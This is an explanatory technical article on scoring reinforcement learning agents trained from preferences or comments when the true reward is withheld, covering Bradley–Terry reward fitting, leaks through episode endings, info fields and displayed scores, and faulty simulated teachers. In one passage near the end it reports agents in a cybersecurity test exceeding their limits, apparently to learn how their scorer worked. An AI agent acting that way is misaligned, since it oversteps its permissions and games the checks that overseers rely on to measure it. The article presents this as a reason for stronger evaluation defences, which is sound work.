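# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents trained from feedback when the true reward is withheld

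## What it means to train on feedback and score on a withheld reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that a formula computes at every step, such as points won in a video game or the forward speed of a simulated robot. The formula is easy to write for Pong but hard to write for most things people would like a machine to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg, where it is unclear how to turn sensor readings into a number that is high when the job has gone well. A rough formula can reward unintended behavior. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in the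 boat-racing game CoastRunners that learned to loop forever collecting bonus points without finishing the race.

One option is to drop the formula and train the agent on feedback about its behaviour. The feedback may be preferences between two clips, ratings, corrections or comments. The source of the feedback, called the teacher, can be a person, a program or another model.

Researchers who develop these methods nevertheless tend to test them on tasks that do have a formula. They hide the formula from the agent during training, then use it to score the agent afterwards. This hidden formula, which defines success in the experiment, is the true reward. Shah and colleagues described the practice as typical in 2021, and papers from 2026 still follow it. Whether a high score proves that the agent learned from its feedback depends on how the experiment was set up.

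### True return and learned return

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard formal model, the Markov decision process. At each step the environment (the game or the simulator) is in some state $s$. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which depends on $s$ and $a$ and on nothing earlier. A reward function $r$ assigns the number $r(s,a)$ to the step. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting: for each state it gives a probability to every available action. One run from a starting state to the end is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory, $\tau$. The return of a trajectory of $H$ steps is the sum of its rewards,

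$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,r(s_h,a_h).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the plain total, which is the figure on a game's scoreboard. Experimenters usually train agents with some discounting but report the plain total.

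Now write $\hat r$ for the learned reward, a function that a program has fitted to the teacher's feedback. Any policy then has two expected returns:

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad J_{\hat r}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_h \hat r(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

$J_r$ is the true return and $J_{\hat r}$ is the learned return. The expectation averages over starting states and over randomness in the environment and the policy. Experimenters estimate it by running the policy for a number of episodes and taking the mean return.

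Training changes $\pi$ to raise $J_{\hat r}$, and the experimenter then reports $J_r$. In a clean experiment, only the feedback connects the two. If $\hat r$ ranks behaviours much as $r$ does, a policy that does well on one will do well on the other. But if $\hat r$ misjudges some behaviours, training may steer the policy towards them, and the learned return then keeps rising while the true return stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

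### How an agent learns from preferences

Preferences between clips are among the most common kinds of feedback. The reference point for learning from them is still the 2017 procedure of Christiano and colleagues, which runs as a loop.

The agent acts in the environment, and the program stores its trajectories. The program cuts pairs of short segments from them and shows each pair to the teacher as movie clips of one or two seconds. The teacher marks one clip as better, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The contractors who served as teachers in 2017 had a one- or two-sentence description of each task and answered the average query in three to five seconds. A whole run required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

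A neural network then has to turn these verdicts into a reward. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Call the two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$. The model takes the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$ to be

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

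The predicted chance that the first clip is preferred depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the sums are equal, 73% when the first clip's sum is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Elo ratings in chess work on the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that the predictions agree with the verdicts as well as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

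$$\text{loss}(\hat r)=-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ records the teacher's judgment, with all its weight on the preferred clip or half on each for a tie. Suppose the model gives the first clip a 73% chance of being preferred. The pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the teacher chooses that clip and about 1.31 if the teacher chooses the other. The fitting procedure adjusts $\hat r$ to reduce the loss.

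The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning with $\hat r$ as the reward. All the steps run at the same time, so as the policy improves, its new behaviour produces new clips, and new verdicts revise $\hat r$. Christiano and colleagues also trained several reward networks and averaged their outputs, preferred to query pairs on which the networks disagreed, and assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

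Little of this has changed. *UBP2* (2026) fits its learned reward with the same formula and focuses on choosing informative pairs within a limited feedback budget, the number of queries the agent may put to the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows the 2017 recipe, including the ensemble of three networks, in an experiment that samples 100,000 comparisons from 500 stored trajectories. Those trajectories come from runs trained on the task's true preferences or reward. The comparisons may therefore cover good behaviour that an agent with only feedback would have to find for itself, which makes the test easier than the loop above.

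The Bradley–Terry formula also explains why the learned return doesn't work as a score. Adding 5 to $\hat r$ at every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length, because the extra amount cancels. The data therefore don't determine the learned reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues treated its scale as arbitrary too, and rescaled $\hat r$ to a convenient spread before training on it. So a learned return of 300 doesn't correspond to any particular number of game points, and a run with a learned return of 400 isn't necessarily better.

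### Feedback other than preferences

A teacher can rate one piece of behaviour with a number, or correct the agent by sharing control with it and improving on what it did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and descriptions that assign a value to some feature of the agent's states and actions. It treats each kind as a choice the teacher makes from a set of options, and uses a rule to link that choice to trajectories.

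*LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) has eight sets of problems, from choosing between slot machines to moving a robot arm, in which the agent reads an instruction and then a written comment after each action. The comments can report how well the agent is doing, suggest what to do next or explain what was wrong with an earlier move. The software still computes a numerical reward at every step, but it is "for evaluation, not for agent learning". Cheng and colleagues point out that a comment containing the reward just received turns the problem back into ordinary reinforcement learning. An experimenter who wants to withhold the reward therefore has to check the content of the comments as well as which variables the agent can read.

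Some methods adjust the policy directly from the feedback, without learning a reward. COACH, an earlier method that Kaufmann and colleagues describe in their survey, treats a person's approval or disapproval as a sign of how much better or worse an action was than the agent's current behavior. According to the survey, learning without a reward model was rare for a long time and then came back, mostly in the fine-tuning of language models. These methods have no $J_{\hat r}$, but an experimenter can still measure $J_r$ and plot them on the same chart as methods that learn a reward.

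### Why withhold a reward one already has

Christiano and colleagues distinguished two ways of judging an agent. Quantitative evaluation applies when a reward function $r$ generates the teacher's preferences, meaning that the teacher always prefers the segment with the higher total $r$. An agent that learns from these preferences should collect a lot of $r$, ideally almost as much as one trained on $r$ directly. Qualitative evaluation is for tasks with no reward function. A person reads the goal in plain language, watches the agent and judges how well it did, and the researchers publish videos.

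A simulated teacher, a program that computes its preferences from the true reward, can meet the strict condition by construction, but human teachers may not. For example, the standard robot tasks of 2017 penalized large torques (twisting forces at the robot's joints), which people cannot see in a two-second clip. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty. If they had kept it, their agents would have lost reward for something that a viewer's feedback could not have taught them, and the true return would have understated how well the agents learned.

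Later work often relaxes the condition. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the program samples each preference with Bradley–Terry probabilities computed from a reward that the agent never observes, so the better trajectory is usually preferred, but not always. The paper describes this as standard practice, used only for controlled evaluation. Theoretical work also separates the feedback used for training from the reward used for scoring. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) analyses a learner that runs two policies from a common starting state and finds out only which trajectory the teacher preferred. The paper bounds the learner's regret, which is the value lost by not following the best policy from the start. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the learned policy's value approaches the best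 possible value, measured by rewards that the learner never saw. The guarantee assumes that the teacher's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and makes technical assumptions about the reward and the environment.

In a benchmark such as Pong, researchers could train directly on the reward function, but they withhold it so that the task can stand in for tasks that have none. Christiano and colleagues stated that their ultimate purpose is to solve tasks without a reward function, and that familiar tasks help show whether the method works. Unlike tasks without a reward function, these benchmarks provide a score that any laboratory can easily compute in the same way, and they allow a direct comparison with an agent trained on the reward.

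The score is therefore useful only to the extent that results on the benchmark carry over to the tasks people care about. The 2017 paper tested this on a small scale. Using the parameters from the benchmark runs, the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 queries in less than an hour, and a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg with 800. With about 1,300 queries, they taught a driving agent to stay level with other cars, which it did much of the time, though changes of background confused it. These results are encouraging but limited, since they cover only three behaviours, the researchers themselves were the teachers, and the evidence is videos. Nobody could say how close the robot's backflip was to the best possible one.

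Shah and colleagues doubted that the usual benchmarks are good stand-ins. The benchmarks' designers wanted tasks that were hard for reinforcement learning, but the environment in such a task can still reveal a good deal about the goal.

### What a return score can support

In *REBEL*, Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023) give a typical example of using the true return as the score. They trained simulated walking and running robots on preferences from simulated teachers. The policy maximised a learned reward, while the charts plotted what they called the "true and hidden" return for their method and two rivals, with a dotted line for the highest return available. They justified this metric by saying that the eventual goal of any reinforcement learning agent is to maximise expected episodic return, and that the literature uses the metric widely.

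That reason doesn't quite fit, because it applies to an agent that trains on the true reward, whereas the agent in *REBEL* maximises $J_{\hat r}$. Plotting $J_r$ is justified because the simulated teachers took their preferences from $r$, so $r$ represents what the teacher wants. A better argument is that the method's main novelty is to include the current policy's learned return in the objective that fits $\hat r$. The method itself therefore shifts the learned return, which makes that return useless for comparing it with rivals. None of the three methods can change how the true return is measured.

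A chart of this kind can be evidence for several claims, some of which may be true when others are false. The most direct claim is that the agent does the task. A high true return is good evidence of this to the extent that the reward formula captures the task. Where a task has a clear point of success, researchers can check the return against the success rate. *PAWS* (2026) compares methods by success rate and also gives mean returns, and the order of the methods on each task is largely the same by either measure.

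An agent's return is not enough to establish that it learned from the feedback. Shah and colleagues cite curiosity-driven agents that received no reward signal but still tended to score well on Atari games, because in many of them an agent that fails to make winning moves gets stuck or dies. An agent trained on feedback might have earned part of its score in the same way. To find out how much, the experimenter needs a second agent trained without useful feedback.

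Papers mostly use returns to argue that one method beats another. For that purpose, the absolute level matters less than the conditions of the comparison, above all the feedback budget. On the Drawer Open task in *PAWS*, one version of the new method has the lowest mean return of eight entries when it learns from 50 preferences (1104, with a wide spread), but the second highest when it learns from 500 (1634). Seeing the result for only one of these budgets would give a reader the wrong idea of the method.

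Researchers hope the method will work with people, but a return earned from a simulated teacher is at best indirect evidence that it will. Chakraborty and colleagues programmed mistakes and short-sightedness into their simulated teachers to make them more humanlike. They acknowledged that human feedback would be the ideal test but is hard to collect in the amounts a benchmark needs.

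## Keeping reward information out of the training environment

An experimenter can remove the reward from everything the agent receives and still leave clues to it in the environment. A reward leak is any route other than the feedback by which information about the true reward reaches the agent. If a task has a leak, the agent may have earned some of its true return by following the clues, and the experimenter can't tell how much from the return alone.

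An audit can start with how episodes end, since this commonly leaks reward information and is easy to miss. It can then check the flags and other fields that the software returns with each observation, scores shown on the screen, the state to which the agent returns after a failure, and any information the agent had before training began. Experimenters can also leak reward information by tuning a method on its true returns.

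### How the end of an episode gives the task away

In many benchmark tasks, episodes can end early. In CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, the episode ends when the pole falls. In MountainCar, it ends when the car reaches the top of the mountain. Designers write these rules by hand for each task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rules speed up training because the agent spends less time in situations where its actions no longer matter. But a rule that ends the episode on failure also defines what counts as failure.

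Take an agent whose learned reward is useless: $\hat r$ outputs the same number $c$ at every step, whatever the agent does. If the episode lasts $T$ steps, the learned return is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c = cT.$$

Suppose the learned reward is a constant $c$ per step, and no reward is added after an episode ends. If $c$ is positive, the agent maximizes its learned return by making the episode last as long as possible. If $c$ is negative, it does so by ending the episode as soon as possible. Discounting changes the size of the return but not which behavior is best. In CartPole, any positive $c$ therefore makes balancing the pole the best policy, and in MountainCar any negative $c$ makes driving to the top the best policy. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations and preferences, warns that reward learning in these two tasks comes down to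 "a single bit: the sign of the reward".

Preferences between clips of equal length can't supply that bit, because they leave the learned reward's zero point open. Raising $\hat r$ by a constant $b$ at every step still changes the learned return:

$$J_{\hat r+b}(\pi)=J_{\hat r}(\pi)+b\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[T].$$

When every episode has the same length, the extra term is the same for all policies, so it does not affect which one is best. When the length varies, the term favours long or short episodes depending on the sign of $b$, which depends on how the programmer initialises and rescales the network. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to have a mean of zero. If their episodes had ended on failure, an agent stuck in below-average behaviour could have raised its learned return by failing quickly.

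The best-known measurement of the effect comes from learning by demonstration. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. A common choice of reward is $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, where $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's probability that action $a$ in state $s$ came from the expert. This reward is never negative. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for everything, which made the reward a positive constant. They trained an agent with this reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes end when it falls. The agent reached a true return of around 1000, about a third of the expert's, without using any demonstrations.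 It also outperformed behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly.

The imitation documentation cites this result as GAIL reaching a third of expert performance without seeing demonstrations. That is accurate, but the original result covers only Hopper, where a constant positive reward happens to reproduce the true reward's bonus for every step survived.

On tasks that the agent should finish quickly, the same formula does harm. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A rival policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. Write $r_1$ for the learned reward of the move from 1 to 2 and $r_2$ for the move to the goal. The step back earns roughly nothing, because the expert never takes it. The expert's learned return is higher only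 if

$$r_1+\gamma r_2 > r_1+\gamma^2 r_1+\gamma^3 r_2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_1<\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\,r_2.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the detour would fail to increase the return only if $r_1$ were less than about 2% of $r_2$. With the best possible discriminator for these two policies, $r_1$ is about 63% of $r_2$, so the detour increases the return. In a more realistic test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. With the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent failed completely.

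This bias can also make two versions of one algorithm look like a good method and a bad one. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair designed to expose it. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop immediately. Freire and colleagues gave three implementations of GAIL demonstrations from an optimal expert. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The other succeeded on EarlyTerm− and failed on EarlyTerm+. A researcher who tested only on tasks that reward survival would have ranked the three wrongly, or at least for the wrong reason. Both tasks are tiny, so they are worth running before any larger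 benchmark.

### Fixing the episode length

Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their 2017 experiments. Their robot tasks normally end when, for example, the robot falls over. They let the episode continue and added a penalty to the reward, which the agent had to learn. The Atari games still restarted after they ended, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over, so it saw one continuous episode. When a simulated teacher gave the feedback, the researchers replaced the end of the game with a penalty in every game except Pong. After these changes, the agent still received information about failure through the teacher's comparisons.

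The standard Atari settings listed in their appendix include one that ends an episode when the agent loses a life, though without restarting the game. This is hard to reconcile with the account above, so anyone who reproduces the experiment should check in the code what the agent receives.

Researchers can now get tasks with these changes already made. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a suite that combines diagnostic tasks with standard benchmarks adapted to remove episode boundaries and other side channels. By default, the imitation library also stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, the related method AIRL, or the method of Christiano and colleagues on episodes of varying length. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which learns from single steps and so can't exploit the leak.

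Fixing the episode length has drawbacks. A robot that falls early may spend the rest of the episode on the floor, generating data of little use. It can also be unclear what an agent should do if it reaches its goal before the episode ends. Amanda Dsouza, writing as amy12xx in *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022), notes this problem in seals, because its fixed-length tasks keep the original set of actions.

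Without the leak, a low score may also reflect poor exploration rather than poor feedback. In DERAIL's Branching task, the agent has to choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, and any mistake leads to a dead end with no reward. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. The method of Christiano and colleagues scored lower than methods that learn from demonstrations, probably because a teacher can't prefer a successful path until the agent has found one. Returns on this task rose when Freire and colleagues made the agent take a random action 10% of the time while collecting clips.

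Kostrikov and colleagues corrected the algorithm and left the episodes unchanged. They modeled the end of an episode as a move into an extra state that the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. If that reward is $\rho$ per step, the value of everything after the last real step, discounted to that step, is $\rho\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ instead of zero, or $99\rho$ when $\gamma=0.99$. The learned reward is high if ending the episode is typical of the expert and low if it is typical of a clumsy agent. With this change, the agent learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations.

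Dsouza describes the correction as plugging the leak, but the maintainers of imitation argue that it only ensures that all algorithms can exploit the leak equally well. Their argument is stronger, because the end of an episode still separates failure (or success) from everything else. The algorithm only has to learn whether ending is good or bad, and a few demonstrations may be enough for that. The correction therefore makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, but their returns can still be much higher than on a task for which nobody had written a termination rule.

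The maintainers accept variable-length episodes for research on the bias itself and for routine tests that the code runs. They also accept them for tasks where the termination rule is trivial and the target behaviour is complex, such as a robot that has to solve a Rubik's cube in episodes that end if it falls over. The agent learns very little about solving the cube from knowing that falling is bad. The maintainers still want the paper to disclose the side channel prominently.

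It also matters whether both success and failure can end an episode early. Dsouza trained an agent with an uninformative negative reward on several maze tasks where only success ended the episode early, and it learned to reach the goal. It failed on a task where stepping into lava also ended the episode, because neither a positive nor a negative reward favours the goal over the lava. This evidence is thin. It comes from a blog post with three runs per maze task, and simple constant rewards didn't work in her experiments. But the lava result is what the formula $cT$ predicts.

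### Flags, other fields and on-screen scores

Fixing the episode length does not keep reward information from the agent if the software reports success in another way. In Gym, a widely used interface for these tasks, every step returns an observation, a reward, a flag for the end of the episode and extra information. Dsouza points to two fields of this extra information. One records whether the episode ended because time ran out or because the agent reached a final state. The other, in Gym's robotics tasks, records whether the agent has achieved its goal.

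Such fields can affect training even if the experimenter never chose to use them. Stable Baselines 3, a popular library of reinforcement learning algorithms, uses the time-limit field to adjust the reward of the last step. The fixed-length CartPole in seals avoids the problem by always reporting that the episode is still going and returning an empty collection of fields. For other tasks, a small piece of code between the environment and the agent can do the same. It passes on the observation, blanks the rest and saves the original values for scoring.

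An agent's observations may reveal the reward. Atari games display the score, so Christiano and colleagues covered it with a black rectangle in all seven games they used. They also hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Unlike with a termination rule, the agent still needs feedback to learn that a higher score is better. After that, the reward network can predict the teacher's preferences by reading the digits, without learning anything about ships or bricks. A method that succeeds this way may fail on tasks that don't display a score. Some ready-made tasks still have this leak. According to the package description of seals (*Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*), its Atari games have constant-length episodes, but most of their observations still include the score.

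An experimenter can also hide too much. Gleave and colleagues add to the observation any information needed to compute the reward. If the reward depends on how far a robot has travelled but the observation omits its position, two situations that look identical to the agent can deserve different rewards, and no amount of feedback will teach it to tell them apart. The observation should contain the facts on which the reward depends, but not the reward or a running total of it. Enduro's speedometer is a borderline case because speed is a fact about the game but also a good guide to how well the agent is racing.

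### What a restart teaches

An agent that isn't told when an episode ends still sees what happens next, which is usually a return to the start. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) encountered this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, where they trained agents with no reward from the game. The agents instead received an internal reward for reaching situations they couldn't yet predict. The researchers removed the end-of-episode signal because it would have spoiled the experiment. In a game such as Breakout, an agent that gets +1 for every step alive achieves a high score.

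The agents learned to avoid dying anyway. Death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it brought little internal reward. In Breakout, dying also replaced an unusual pattern of broken bricks with the familiar full wall. The curious agents collected more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games when they used the better of the two main ways of representing the screen. In a few games they did worse than random.

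Some methods that train agents from feedback add a bonus for novelty to make the agent explore. Freire and colleagues tried one such bonus with the method of Christiano and colleagues. In a game that restarts after failure, the bonus by itself can teach the agent to survive, and experimenters may then attribute the agent's survival to the feedback. They can't remove restarts from a game that has to end, but they can keep the bonus identical across the methods they compare and measure its contribution with a control agent that gets the bonus but no useful feedback.

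### Prior knowledge and language agents

Burda and colleagues suggested that curiosity works so well in games because designers lay them out to guide a player from one challenge to the next. An agent with no prior knowledge can benefit from that design. A language model starts with far more knowledge, since its pretraining data may describe the game, the type of puzzle or even the benchmark.

LLF-Bench, in which agents learn from written comments, is designed to make it harder to succeed by recall. Cheng and colleagues wrote between about 4 and 20 versions of each instruction and each type of comment, and the software can pick among them at random, so an agent can't rely on one exact wording. Some tasks also change their hidden parameters at every reset, such as the order of actions in the slot-machine problems and the connections between rooms in the navigation problems. The best action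 in one attempt may therefore be wrong in the next. The instruction is also part of the environment rather than the agent's own prompt, which discourages developers from writing a special prompt for each task.

Changing the hidden parameters is a stronger defence than paraphrasing the instructions. Paraphrasing tests whether an agent can handle new wording, a known weakness of 2023 models, but it doesn't remove the agent's prior knowledge of the task. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables however the instruction describes it, so a model that can already write one doesn't need feedback to succeed.

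The instruction can also leak reward information. Cheng and colleagues observe that if a model can tell from the instruction and its observations whether it has succeeded, it can in principle learn by trial and error without any feedback, using its own judgement of success as the reward. They designed their tasks so that an agent can recognise success but can't easily work out the best policy without further learning. An agent could therefore earn a high return on LLF-Bench while ignoring the comments. Cheng and colleagues provide a debugging setting that turns off all comments, and it would also work for a control agent.

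Some tasks offer "complete" instructions, which contain enough information to infer the best policy, so an experiment on learning should use the basic instructions instead. By default, the agent receives every type of feedback that a task supports, including one that states the reward or success signal in words. Experimenters should turn that type off and keep the feedback that explains past actions or suggests future ones.

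The software returns the numerical reward together with the flags for the end of the episode, and only a convention keeps the agent from reading it. In Cheng and colleagues' sample program, the reward is added to a running total for scoring, and the agent chooses its actions from the observation, the instruction and the comments. This works only if every developer writes the program that way and the agent doesn't look for the reward. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in a cybersecurity test had exceeded their limits, apparently mainly to learn how their automatic scorer worked. Experimenters therefore have to enforce the withholding. For an agent that can run code or open files, that means computing the reward on a machine the agent can't reach and sending back only the observation,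 the instruction and the comments.

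## Choosing who gives the feedback: simulated teachers and people

Once the environment no longer reveals the reward, an agent can learn about it only from its teacher. In most published experiments the teacher is simulated and prefers whichever clip earns more true reward, mainly because people are slow and expensive. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) used human labels to train a simulated two-legged robot on three tasks. This required 2,033 participants, who gave an average of 138 judgments each, or about 280,000 in total. A program can supply that many labels almost instantly, and every laboratory that runs it gets the same kind of teacher.

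Evaluation with a simulated teacher is circular because the same formula, $r$, produces both the labels and the score. A high true return shows that the method reconstructed $r$ from comparisons made with $r$. This is useful to know because the method gets only a limited number of answers and has no access to the reward values. But a high return can't show that $r$ describes what anyone wants, or that a person would have given the same answers.

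The circularity also makes the learning problem easier. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a preference depends only on the reward summed over each clip, which is true of the usual simulated teacher but may not be true of people. Papers rarely check whether it is. Metcalf and colleagues complain that earlier studies tested human feedback only with their own new method, so comparisons between methods relied on simulated teachers alone.

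### B-Pref's simulated teachers

A perfect simulated teacher is an unrealistic stand-in for a person, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) builds its benchmark around simulated teachers with deliberate faults. The teacher program receives two clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, each $H$ timesteps long, and goes through up to four steps.

1. It adds up the true reward in each clip. If neither total reaches a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, it discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows anything worth choosing.
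2. If the two totals differ by less than $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls a tie and returns a label with half the weight on each clip.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, with probabilities given by the formula below.
4. With probability $\epsilon$ it then reverses its choice, to imitate an accidental error.

The formula in the third step is a version of Bradley–Terry with two extra parameters:

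$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j]=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big)+\exp\big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\big)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the teacher picks the better clip. At $\beta=0$ it picks either clip with equal probability, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity it always picks the clip with the higher sum. The teacher's $\gamma$ is separate from the agent's discount factor. It makes the teacher short-sighted by giving full weight to the last step and less to earlier steps. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last, and the final seven steps carry more than half of the weight.

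Lee and colleagues defined six teachers, and all but Oracle have exactly one fault, so that an experimenter can measure each fault separately.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta\to\infty$, $\gamma=1$, $\epsilon=0$, both thresholds 0 | Always prefers the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | $\beta=1$ | Chooses at random, favouring the better clip |
| Mistake | $\epsilon=0.1$ | Reverses one answer in ten |
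| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}}>0$ | Discards pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}}>0$ | Calls a tie when the totals are close |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.9$ | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

The appendix of *B-Pref* lists $\epsilon=0$ for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the Oracle teacher, so the 0.1 in the main text must be the intended value.

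The thresholds can't be fixed numbers, because rewards on one task may be far larger than on another. Lee and colleagues set them to

$$\delta=\frac{H}{T}\,R_{\text{avg}}\times 0.1,$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the agent's current average true return. Suppose an agent earns 600 over an episode of 1,000 steps. A typical 50-step clip then has a total of 30, and the threshold is 3. The Skip teacher discards a pair if both clips earn less than 3, and the Equal teacher calls a tie if they differ by less than 3. As the agent improves, both teachers raise their standards.

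Lee and colleagues made no such adjustment for Stoc, whose $\beta$ is 1 on every task. At this setting, a clip with a 5-point lead is preferred more than 99% of the time, while a 1-point lead is much less decisive. Multiplying all the rewards on a task by ten would leave the task unchanged but make Stoc behave almost like Oracle. Stoc's results therefore aren't directly comparable across tasks.

### What the faults did to PEBBLE and PrefPPO

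Lee and colleagues tested two methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. PrefPPO is their reimplementation of the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, using a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. In PEBBLE, the agent first explores without feedback, so that its first clips show varied behaviour. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, recalculating the stored rewards whenever $\hat r$ changes. To make the comparison fair, they gave both methods the exploration phase and the same rule for choosing queries. They scored the walking agents by true return relative to an agent trained on the true reward, and the robot arms by success rate.

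PEBBLE beat PrefPPO on most tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arms. Both methods did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are all correct, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, which sometimes label the worse clip as better. Even one wrong label in ten hurt performance. Lee and colleagues tried softening the labels during fitting, as Christiano and colleagues had done to allow for human error, but this helped only marginally with Mistake. *B-Pref* charts the results for Myopic but does not discuss them.

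On the harder walking task, where the robot has four legs, agents learned more from Skip and Equal than from Oracle. In a related test with Equal, agents that asked about the pairs their reward networks were most uncertain about received more ties than other agents and still earned higher returns, so they evidently learned something from the ties. When two clips are almost equally good, Oracle has to pick a winner, and the fitting procedure then pushes the learned reward to score them differently.

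Theory also gives reason to doubt that perfect labels are the best case. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half. Gambling is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, so the agent should gamble, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so it should play safe. In both cases, a teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher total ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing. The agent therefore cannot learn whether to gamble from these labels, however many it receives. It can learn this from a teacher that chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, because how often the teacher prefers each clip depends on the difference between their totals.

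### Errors that depend on the clips

Mistake reverses a label with the same probability whether the two clips are nearly identical or one is obviously better. A person is more likely to go wrong on the nearly identical pair. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the constant $\epsilon$ with a function $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ that gives the probability of a wrong label for each pair. If $T_o$ is the probability that an error-free teacher prefers a given clip, the faulty teacher prefers it with probability

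$$T_n(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=T_o(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)\,(1-N)+T_o(\tau_2\succ\tau_1)\,N.$$

Li and colleagues tried several versions of $N$. One puts the errors on pairs whose states and actions are close together, another on pairs that differ greatly in joint torque, and a third on pairs with nearly equal total reward under the agent's current learned reward. Hybrid versions combine two of these conditions. They trained agents on three simulated running and walking robots with error rates from 10% to 40%. Their main learning method was RIME, which tries to detect wrong labels by finding those that disagree strongly with its reward model's predictions.

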